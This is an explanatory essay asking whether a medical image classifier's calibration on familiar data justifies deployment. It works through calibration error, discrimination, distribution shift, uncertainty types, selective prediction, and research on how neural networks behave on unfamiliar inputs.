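# Is calibrated uncertainty on familiar inputs enough to justify deploying a model in safety-critical settings?

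## The claim and the terms it uses

A classifier is a machine-learning model that takes an input, such as an X-ray image, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. Most modern classifiers also output a probability for each label, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. In medicine, transport and other settings where a wrong answer can injure someone, the confidence can matter as much as the label, because people and other machines act on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic network should pass a doubtful case to a doctor.

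Some medical products already act on a model's confidence without a doctor's review. ChestLink, a chest X-ray system, writes the final report itself when it is "highly confident that the image features no abnormalities" and leaves every other image to a radiologist, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for a similar system in breast screening. The AI alone reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to Constantin (2026) in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*.

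Neither company argues from calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it turns out to be right. But suppose that another maker does. It offers a hospital a chest X-ray classifier with two labels, "normal" and "abnormal", and tells the buyer that the model is calibrated on data from three large hospitals and "unsure" about anything else. Written out, the argument runs:

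1. On familiar inputs, the model's confidence matches its accuracy.
2. On unfamiliar inputs, the model gives a neutral answer.
3. A neutral answer leads to a safe action.
4. So the model may be deployed.

A neutral answer is the low-commitment output a model falls back to when it has no usable evidence. It might be equal probabilities for every label, an average value, or the training base rates (the share of training cases with each label). These can differ widely. If 5% of the training X-rays were abnormal, the base-rate answer is a 5% chance of abnormality and the equal-probability answer is 50%.

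Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, makes nearly the same argument, proposing promises about how a clinical model should behave. Its probabilities should match outcomes within its intended use, its uncertainty should rise as inputs depart from the training data, and it should defer to human review when appropriate. But Kelly asks for more than the maker above offers, including separate evidence for each patient subgroup and repeated checks after deployment, with suspension as a possible penalty.

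The premises can fail independently, so they need separate tests. For premise 1, a tester compares the model's stated probabilities with outcomes on fresh data from the same hospitals. For premise 2, the tester gives the model inputs from elsewhere and checks how its confidence changes. The tester also checks whether the low-confidence answers are the wrong ones, since a wrong answer at high confidence triggers no safeguard and becomes a silent failure. Premise 3 depends mostly on what the hospital's software and staff do when a neutral answer arrives. The step to 4 depends on whether all of these tests were large and realistic enough to represent real use.

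### Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

A model gives each label $j$ a probability $p_j(x)$ on input $x$. Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities, $c(x) = \max_j p_j(x)$. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) explain in *Second opinion needed* that, with two labels, a probability near 0 or 1 means high confidence and one near 0.5 means low confidence. A 3% probability of "abnormal" is therefore 97% confidence in "normal".

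Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated when, for every value $p$ from 0 to 1,

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is defined over a whole population of inputs, so a model can be calibrated on one population and not on another. Calibration guarantees nothing about any one patient, who will care more about the reliability of her own result than about the average.

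No finite test set can check the equation at every $p$. Testers instead sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the comparison into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

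Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total. Suppose the chest X-ray classifier reads 1,000 new images from its own three hospitals:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 246 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
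| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 465 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. Comparing overall confidence (84.0%) with overall accuracy (82.1%) gives a gap of only 1.9 points, because the model's underconfidence in the middle bin partly cancels its overconfidence elsewhere. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in different bins can't cancel, but the result still depends on how the tester draws the bins.

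In the top bin, an average confidence of 96% implies about 20 mistakes in 500 images, but the classifier made 35. Although the gap between confidence and accuracy is only three percentage points, a hospital that acts only on the high-confidence answers would face nearly double the error rate implied by the model's confidence.

### Discrimination and base rates

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich describes a classifier that predicts class 1 with probability 0.7 for every case in a data set where 70% of cases belong to class 1. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but a doctor learns nothing from it about any particular patient.

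Dietterich's constant classifier lacks discrimination, the ability to score cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. If two abnormal X-rays score 0.9 and 0.4 and two normal ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the abnormal image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. The constant classifier's AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

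High discrimination does not imply calibration either. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026) point out in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* that AUROC does not show whether a model's probabilities are reliable. For example, if a model ranks every case correctly, halving all its scores leaves AUROC at 1 but can make the probabilities badly wrong.

In failure detection, testers apply the same measure to confidence itself, to check whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) separates this from calibration because rescaling a model's confidence can repair calibration but not a poor ranking, since it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

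The base rate, which medicine calls prevalence, is the share of cases in a population that have the outcome. It varies widely between settings. Oxipit says that up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care may show no abnormality, and Vara puts the normal share of screening mammograms at around 97%. The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on the base rate. If 500 of 1,000 images are abnormal, a detector that flags 90% of abnormal images and clears 90% of normal ones raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are abnormal, the same detector raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% are correct.

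### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is familiar if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same mix of patients, machines, diseases and labelling practices, and unfamiliar if it comes from a different one. An X-ray from a new hospital can be unfamiliar in this sense even if it looks ordinary to a radiologist. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The term covers at least six situations that a tester should distinguish.

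| Shift | Chest X-ray example | Do the labels still include the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded input | The patient moved and the image is blurred | Yes, though the image may no longer show it |
| New site or device | A rural clinic uses a portable machine | Yes |
| Changed prevalence | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter | Yes |
| Unseen subtype | A lung disease absent from the training data, which belongs under "abnormal" | Yes |
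| Wholly foreign input | Someone files a knee X-ray as a chest X-ray | No |
| Changed relation between input and outcome | The hospital revises its definition of "abnormal" | Yes, but it may be a different label from before |

Developers expect several of these. Vara says performance may drift because of new hardware, sites with different workflows and a widening age range for screening. Its safety system returns a site to full radiologist reading when monitored signals leave set limits. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* adds low-quality images and uncommon types of lesion to the list.

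Statisticians classify shifts by which probabilities change. In covariate shift, as Kompa and colleagues define it, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label given an input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A new device may cause this kind of shift. In label shift, the mix of labels changes while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. A rise in pneumonia is label shift if the disease looks the same as before. By Bayes' rule, label shift also changes $P(y \mid x)$, just as the alarms above became much weaker evidence of an abnormality when abnormal images became rare.

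A change in the relation between input and outcome can be harder still. If the mix of images stays the same and only their correct labels change, the model will give the same answers with the same confidence as before, so premise 2 offers no protection.

Whether an input is an unseen subtype or wholly foreign depends on the model's labels. Su and colleagues illustrate subtypes with a model that learns "vehicle" from airplanes and automobiles and "animal" from birds and cats, and is then given ships and deer, which both have a correct label. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) treats 26 skin conditions as known and many others as outliers, including angiosarcoma, a rare cancer. A classifier that must choose among the 26 has no right answer for angiosarcoma, so a neutral output is the best it can do. For a classifier with the labels "benign" and "malignant",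 angiosarcoma is an unseen subtype of "malignant", and a neutral output fails to flag a cancer.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Low confidence can reflect noise in the case itself or a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land on "head" or "tail" and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone might give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the second question, while nothing available would settle the first. Uncertainty from randomness is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from ignorance, which more information can in principle reduce, is called epistemic.

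For the chest X-ray classifier, a faint shadow that turns out to be disease half the time produces aleatoric uncertainty. An X-ray of a child produces epistemic uncertainty if the model was trained only on adults. Dietterich lists four threats to a classifier's competence. Two of them, ambiguous features and noisy labels, produce aleatoric uncertainty. The other two, sparse training data and a category missing from the training set, produce epistemic uncertainty.

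A single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present, because averaging discards the spread. Suppose ten models fit the training data equally well. On one image, all ten give a 50% chance of abnormality. On another, five give 95% and five give 5%. The average is 50% both times, but it reflects ambiguity in the first image and disagreement between models on the second. Kompa and colleagues demonstrate this with real data on heart disease. They resampled a data set 1,000 times and fitted a simple risk model to each sample. Two patients had fairly similar estimated risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. They would seek more information about the patient with the larger standard deviation before deciding.

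Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source of the uncertainty may not matter when someone has to decide at once. It matters when the person can wait, test further or ask somebody else, which premise 3 assumes is possible. A different kind of scan might resolve the faint shadow, while a radiologist who reads children's X-rays might not need another scan. The hospital cannot tell from the output "50%" which of these to arrange.

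The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clear than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a second measurement can separate two classes that overlapped on the first, so what counts as irreducible depends on the data a model receives. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that recent work has questioned whether the two kinds can be cleanly separated in large models.

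### Selective prediction and coverage

An ordinary classifier returns an answer for every input, even when it has little basis for one. In selective prediction, the model answers only when a score, usually its confidence, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it abstains or passes the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers itself.

For the 1,000 X-rays above, raising the threshold lowers both coverage and the error rate. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and the classifier gets 179 images wrong, an error rate of 17.9%. A threshold of 0.7 cuts coverage to 80% and the error rate among answered images to 11.1%. A threshold of 0.9 cuts them to 50% and 7%.

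One way to choose the threshold is to weigh wrong answers against abstentions. Kompa and colleagues describe a rule that gives a right answer no penalty, a wrong one a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. At confidence $c$, a calibrated model has a chance $1 - c$ of being wrong, so the average penalty for answering is $1 - c$, and the model should abstain whenever $c$ is below $1 - \alpha$. If taking up a radiologist's time is a tenth as bad as making a mistake, the threshold is 0.9. The calculation treats $c$ as the probability that the answer is right, so it holds only for inputs on which the model is calibrated.

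ChestLink uses a one-sided form of selective prediction, issuing reports only for images it classifies as normal. Oxipit says the system can automate up to 30% of a hospital's daily chest X-ray work, which would be its maximum coverage.

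## The case for a neutral answer on unfamiliar inputs, and how models come to give one

Selective prediction is harder to check on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, because nobody can collect fresh cases of every unfamiliar kind. On unfamiliar inputs, the maker of the chest X-ray classifier relies on premise 2, that the model gives a neutral answer. This behavior is desirable, and some networks roughly show it without special design, but others become more confident as inputs move away from the training data.

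### Why a neutral answer is worth having

A confident error usually does more harm than an admission of ignorance. Logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true label. Suppose the chest X-ray classifier has no usable evidence about an image. If it answers with 99% confidence, the loss is 0.01 when the answer is right and 4.61 when it is wrong. If it gives each label 50%, the loss is 0.69 either way. Any other answer has a loss above 0.69 on one of the two labels, so 50% minimizes the worst-case loss.

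In a hospital, a neutral answer can also be used to send the case to a person for review. Kompa and colleagues start from the way doctors already consult each other about puzzling patients. Their example is a model that locates organs in MRI scans and is given a scan of a patient with situs inversus, a condition in which the organs are mirrored. The model should be highly uncertain, which should prompt an expert to look at the scan. When the model abstains, the software could still display its output next to a warning. When they wrote, at the start of 2021, four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

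Kelly worries more about change over time. Patient populations, referral patterns and data quality all drift, and a model that cannot detect the drift can fail without anyone noticing. Kelly illustrates the remedy with PrISM, a prototype that screens referrals to Denmark's national internet-based mental health service. If a patient's data produced more uncertainty than 95% of the validation cases, the system could withhold its recommendation and send the case to a clinician. That threshold refers about 5% of familiar patients by design, but does not determine how many unfamiliar ones the system would catch.

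The evidence from PrISM is modest. Adding noise to the data raised the model's logarithmic loss while its accuracy stayed about the same, and Kelly takes this as an appropriate signal of falling confidence. But the loss also rises when a model makes its errors more confidently, so a rise alone doesn't show growing doubt. A clinic also can't calculate the loss for a new patient, because the formula needs the true outcome. A live system would need something like entropy, which Kelly also recommends. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities.

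A neutral default also covers cases that nobody foresaw, which may be its most important advantage. A hospital can program its software to refuse knee X-rays or images from an unapproved machine if someone anticipates those inputs, but it cannot write a rule for a disease that has not appeared yet.

Without a list of exceptions, a model needs a general way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Many methods use distance from the training data, as Kompa and colleagues observe, but distance is an imperfect measure of whether those data are enough to answer a query. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a synthetic wave pattern that follows an exact rule. Recovering the rule from the training data was enough to answer 56.3% of the queries far from those data. Distance-based methods flagged these queries as the most uncertain, and ensembles (groups of networks whose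 answers are averaged) gave confident wrong answers to them. Few medical tasks follow an exact rule, so the percentage doesn't carry over to a hospital. But the same thing could happen with a new X-ray machine whose images differ from the model's training images but are easy to read. Caution there takes up radiologists' time, while a confident error like the ensembles' could leave a patient undiagnosed.

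### Why ordinary networks can be confident far from their data

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside any one region, the network's scores for the labels follow a simple linear formula,

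$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where $V$ and $a$ are constants for that region. The network then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

The outermost regions extend forever. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the probability of one label tends to 1. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, each label's score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the score with the highest rate and every other score grows without limit. The proof requires that no two labels have identical rows in $V$. Identical rows would be very unusual in a trained network.

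Suppose there are two labels and, on inputs far from anything in the training data, one label's logit exceeds the other's by $0.5\alpha$. The model's confidence in that label rises from 73% at $\alpha = 2$ to 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$, entirely through linear extrapolation.

Temperature scaling, a common way to repair calibration, doesn't help. It divides the scores by a constant $T$, which developers choose using familiar data. With $T = 2$, the example reaches 99.995% confidence at $\alpha = 40$ instead of $\alpha = 20$. A confidence threshold doesn't catch these inputs either, because their confidence is above it.

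The theorem does not directly apply to real images, because their brightness has a limited range and nobody can scale them up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a trained network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then brought the scaled images back into the valid brightness range. Across four data sets, the network's confidence was still above 95% for between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. The problem therefore also affects valid images, though a hospital would be unlikely to have images like these.

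The results were less extreme for pictures of real things. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 73.8% on photographs of classrooms. None of its ten labels was correct for the house numbers or classrooms, so lower confidence was appropriate, but it was still far above the 10% of a neutral answer.

### Training on outliers

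Since adjusting the finished scores could not solve the problem, Hein and colleagues changed the training. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the network for confidence on them. The quantity to minimise became

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\max_k \ln p_k(z)\right].$$

The left-hand term is the usual loss on the training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The right-hand term is the log of the network's highest probability on a noise image $z$, averaged over such images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A tougher version of the method searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the variant that produces the most confidence, and trains on that instead. The average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks was:

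| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Objects from a related set, CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Error on the original task hardly changed. The networks learned to give neutral answers on noise, and this carried over partly to house numbers but almost not at all to classrooms or the CIFAR-100 objects, which look more like the training photographs. Those cases matter more for the X-ray classifier, since a scan from a new hospital looks much more like a familiar scan than like noise.

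Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a similar scheme at about the same time, using large collections of real images as the outliers. In both schemes, developers have to choose the outliers, which gives up part of the advantage of a neutral default. The theorem also still applies after the training. Even after training on worst-case noise, the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence when Hein and colleagues scaled noise images by a median factor of 45.3.

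### Gaussian processes

Other methods build the neutral answer into the model. A Gaussian process, in Kompa and colleagues' account, starts with a probability distribution over the functions that might fit the data and updates it with the training cases. It predicts by similarity. In the simplest version, with training inputs $X$, outcomes $y$ and a similarity function $k$, the prediction for a new case $x_*$ is

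$$m(x_*) = k(x_*, X)\,k(X, X)^{-1}\,y.$$

If similarity falls to zero with distance, a case unlike any in the training data has $k(x_*, X) \approx 0$. The prediction returns to its starting value of zero, and the variance returns to what it was before the model saw any data. The model therefore gives a neutral answer with high uncertainty. Hein and colleagues proved a similar result for radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on training points. Far from all the bumps, every label's score is close to zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal.

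Kompa and colleagues give two reasons why Gaussian processes have not replaced other models. The computation scales poorly with the number of training cases, and someone has to choose the similarity function. That choice is hard for complicated data and harder when the data shift. For example, two X-rays of the same lungs from different machines can differ in almost every pixel.

### Kernel density networks

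Dey, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, whose final version appeared in 2025, keep an ordinary network's regions but replace the straight lines that cause the trouble. Their stated target for the probability of label $y$ is

$$g_y(x) = \begin{cases} P(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ is familiar} \\ P(y) & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

The model should give the true probability of each label on familiar inputs and the label's base rate, $P(y)$, on unfamiliar ones. The base rate follows from Bayes' rule, since $P(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)P(y)$. If the evidence favours no label, $P(x \mid y)$ is the same for every label and cancels out, leaving $P(y)$.

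The method approximates the target in five steps.

1. Train a ReLU network as usual and sort the training cases by the region they fall into. The pattern of active and inactive units identifies each region.
2. Discard the regions that contain no training cases. In each of the others, fit a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve centred on the average of the region's cases, with a width that matches their spread.
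3. For a new input, find the nearest region. To measure distance, consider every path through the network that passes through one unit in each layer. The distance between two inputs is 1 minus the share of paths on which they produce the same pattern of active and inactive units. Dey and colleagues call this the geodesic distance.
4. Score how typical the input is of each label:

$$\hat f_y(x) = \frac{n_{ry}}{n_y}\,G_r(x) + \frac{b}{\log n}$$

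5. Multiply each score by the label's share of the training data, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

In step 4, $G_r(x)$ is the height of the nearest region's Gaussian at $x$. Of the $n_y$ training cases with label $y$, $n_{ry}$ fall in that region. The last term is a small constant that depends on the total number of training cases, $n$, and a chosen number $b$. Near the training data, the Gaussian is much larger than the constant and determines the answer. Far away, the Gaussian shrinks to almost nothing, so every label gets the same score and the label shares determine the answer.

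Suppose there are 950 normal and 50 abnormal training X-rays, and that the region nearest to a new image holds 10 of the normal ones and 40 of the abnormal ones. Write $G$ for the Gaussian's height and $c$ for the constant. The fractions in step 4 are 10/950 for "normal" and 40/50 for "abnormal", and the estimated probability of abnormality simplifies to

$$\frac{0.04\,G + 0.05\,c}{0.05\,G + c}.$$

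| Height of the Gaussian | Probability of "abnormal" |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times the constant | 78.5% |
| 20 times the constant | 42.5% |
| Equal to the constant | 8.6% |
| Zero | 5.0% |

Near the data, the answer is close to the 80% suggested by cases in that region. Far from the data, it is the 5% base rate, which means 95% confidence in "normal" and would pass a confidence threshold of 0.9.

The constant also pulls familiar answers towards the base rate, but less so as the training set grows. The constant shrinks slowly, only halving when the training set grows from a thousand cases to a million. Dey and colleagues report good calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with little loss of accuracy, in tests on tabular data and images. The method's guarantee, however, depends on distance. If an image of a new disease lands near the centre of a region full of normal X-rays, the Gaussian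 is tall there and the method gives a confident answer of "normal".

A newer method reaches equal probabilities instead of base rates. It modifies evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs a count of evidence for each label, as if it had seen that many similar cases. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, show that in the standard version a setting chosen before training fixes the total amount of evidence. Even an ideally trained network would therefore report as much evidence where data are scarce as where they are plentiful. They multiply the evidence by $n\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ estimates how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of $x$:

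$$P(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\alpha_k + n\,d(x)\,p_k(x)}{\alpha_0 + n\,d(x)}$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is an ordinary classifier's probability, $\alpha_k$ is a small starting count for each label and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these counts. With two labels, starting counts of 1 and a classifier that gives one label 90%, the final probability for that label is 89% when $n\,d(x)$ is 98, 70% when it is 2 and 50% when it is 0.

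This method is only as reliable as its density estimate. Carlotti and colleagues prove that its answers approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, provided that the density estimate and the classifier also converge to their true values. Hein and colleagues avoided this kind of approach in 2018 because other researchers had found that density models trained on one set of images could score images from elsewhere as highly typical.

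### Networks that drift towards a constant on their own

All of these methods start from the assumption that an ordinary network won't give a neutral answer unaided. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that it often moves towards one. They call the neutral answer the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

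$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

The neutral answer is a constant that depends on the loss $\mathcal{L}$. For a classifier trained with logarithmic loss, it is the training base rates. For a network that predicts a number and minimises squared error, it is the average of the training values. If the network also predicts a standard deviation, it is that average with a wide spread.

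Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets and then tested them on shifted versions.

| Training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kinds of photograph with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Artistic renditions and sketches of the same classes |
| Product photographs of furniture | Other photographs, clip art and artwork |
| Living things, and non-living things (two sets) | The same classes with different subclasses |
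| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin images | Images of patients from other countries |
| Faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces |

To measure the size of each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the shifted data from the original. It scores 0.5 if it cannot separate the two and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They then measured how far the main network's outputs lay from the constant. The more separable the shifted data were, the closer the outputs came to the constant. The pattern held for images and text, three kinds of loss, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

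The networks that predicted a standard deviation predicted larger ones as the shift grew. This is evidence against the explanation that the networks were simply producing smaller numbers, which would make any classifier look less confident.

The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the rest. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so part of the movement may come from this selection. More generally, the measured distances are averages over whole data sets, which can hide confident answers on individual inputs. If a two-label model gave 50% confidence on nine images in ten and 99% on the tenth, its average confidence would be about 55%, but a tenth of its answers would still pass a 90% threshold.

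#### Shrinking features and leftover biases

Kang and colleagues also looked inside the networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a set of constants called biases, and passes the result on. Training aligns the weights with the patterns, or features, that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that line up less well with the weights, so the multiplication gives smaller numbers. This effect compounds from layer to layer, so by the last layers little of the input's signal remains and the biases largely determine the output.

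This would explain why the outputs become constant. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases contributed to the output, the result was close to the optimal constant. They found the same shrinkage in networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with and without normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network.

They also have a partial proof, for a simplified ReLU network with one bias at the end. The bias depends only on the labels of the training cases nearest the decision boundary, and it matches the optimal constant if those cases have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. In medicine the mix might differ, for example if most of the borderline images show a rare disease.

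#### Turning the constant into an abstention

If developers know which constant a network drifts towards, they can try to make it a safe one. Kang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a game in which a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −4 and an abstention 0. They trained one network to predict the reward for each of the eleven possible actions and then took the action with the highest prediction. Without looking at the image, naming any given class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

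$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5.$$

The constant for abstaining is 0. As a network's outputs drift towards these constants, abstaining becomes the best option. The standard classifier in the comparison predicted only which class was correct. Abstaining was never the correct class, so no amount of drift would lead the classifier to choose it.

The two kinds of model behaved as expected on CIFAR-10 and three other data sets. They earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the reward model abstained more often while the standard classifier almost never did, and the gap between their rewards widened. Kang and colleagues also calibrated a third model on the shifted data to show the best achievable result. The reward model came much closer to that result than the standard classifier did.

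The standard classifier was a weak baseline, however, because it had no confidence threshold. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 80%, so an ordinary selective predictor would abstain below that level. The experiment doesn't show that predicting rewards beats such a threshold, and Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not better than the best existing ones. The experiment does show that two models with the same skill on familiar images can act very differently on unfamiliar ones, depending on the default set by their training.

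The safe default also depended on the task. With the same rewards, the constant for "normal" in the X-ray classifier with 5% abnormal images would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75. That is higher than the 0 for abstaining, so a model that fully reverted to these constants would label every image normal.

#### Where the drift fails

One of two exceptions that Kang and colleagues report is adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to fool a network. On altered digits, the outputs moved away from the constant and the features grew in every layer, probably because the attack aligns the features with the weights. Hein and colleagues saw a similar effect in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which was almost 100% confident on adversarial images.

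The other exception occurred without an attacker. A network that estimated ages from faces drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but it predicted higher ages as impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, a dirty detector plate or a grainy portable X-ray could plausibly push a classifier that associates texture with lung disease towards predicting disease.

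They also list limits of their measurements. The separability score can be high for data that the network handles well, for instance if the test set is a narrow slice of the training set. Distances from the constant are comparable only between data sets with similar mixes of labels. They also cannot fully explain when the drift happens or how far it goes.

### How both findings can be true

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence rises to 100% far from the data, while Kang and colleagues observed outputs settling towards a neutral constant. Both can happen in a small example. Suppose a classifier takes two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and chooses between two equally common labels. One label's score exceeds the other's by $4x_1$, and the classifier ignores $x_2$ because only $x_1$ mattered in training.

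| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: (1, 0) | 4 | 98.2% |
| New direction, ordinary size: (0.01, 1) | 0.04 | 51.0% |
| Same direction, 1,000 times larger: (10, 1,000) | 40 | Almost 100% |

An unfamiliar input of ordinary size varies mostly in directions that the classifier largely ignores, so the answer is nearly neutral. But the classifier still responds slightly to these directions, so moving far enough along one gives one class a large lead over the others. Kang and colleagues tested mostly inputs of ordinary size, and their theory explicitly limits the size. Hein and colleagues' theorem does not have this limit.

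An input with more dimensions can have more directions that a network ignores. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a network responded to just 10 directions among them, a random change would put only about 0.3% of its squared length into those directions on average. With only two measurements, a random change would usually put a much larger share there. But real shifts are not random. Impulse noise on faces apparently changed the input along a direction that the network used, and adversarial attacks search for such directions on purpose.

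Architecture also plays a part, but it doesn't fully explain the difference. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings partly by noting that softmax probabilities are bounded and that normalization limits the size of a network's internal values. This explains well why a plain network that predicts a quantity can give absurdly large values while a classifier cannot. It accounts less well for Hein and colleagues' result, where the problem is a probability of 1, which is within the bounds. Normalization also wasn't necessary for the drift, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinkage without it.

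Hein and colleagues' theorem covers ReLU and close relatives, but many transformers use a smoother function called GELU. Rocha and colleagues later trained 15 small GELU networks to compute $x^2$ from a single number. In 14 of them, the output kept growing as the input moved beyond the training range in either direction.

Normalization can prevent that kind of growth. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks, whose average output after training matches the prediction of a particular Gaussian process. Without layer normalization, there are always training sets for which this average grows without limit. Adding one layer-normalization layer anywhere in the network keeps the average below a fixed bound for any training set. Small real networks behaved the same way on simple curves. But the guarantee depends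 on how training proceeds, because the paper also shows that some networks with the layer can fit the training data equally well and still have unbounded outputs.

A bounded output is also not necessarily neutral. If normalization keeps one label's lead over another below 10, the classifier can still reach 99.995% confidence. Rocha and colleagues see a danger even when networks do revert to a neutral answer, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. A network that estimates drug doses and falls back to the average dose would give an ordinary number, with nothing to show that it did not depend on the patient's data.

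For the chest X-ray classifier, the size of the drift matters as much as its direction, and Kang and colleagues' trend does not establish that size. The drift can be small on unseen subtypes. When Su and colleagues tested image classifiers on such subtypes, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on three of four data sets, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16.

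## Checking calibration on familiar inputs

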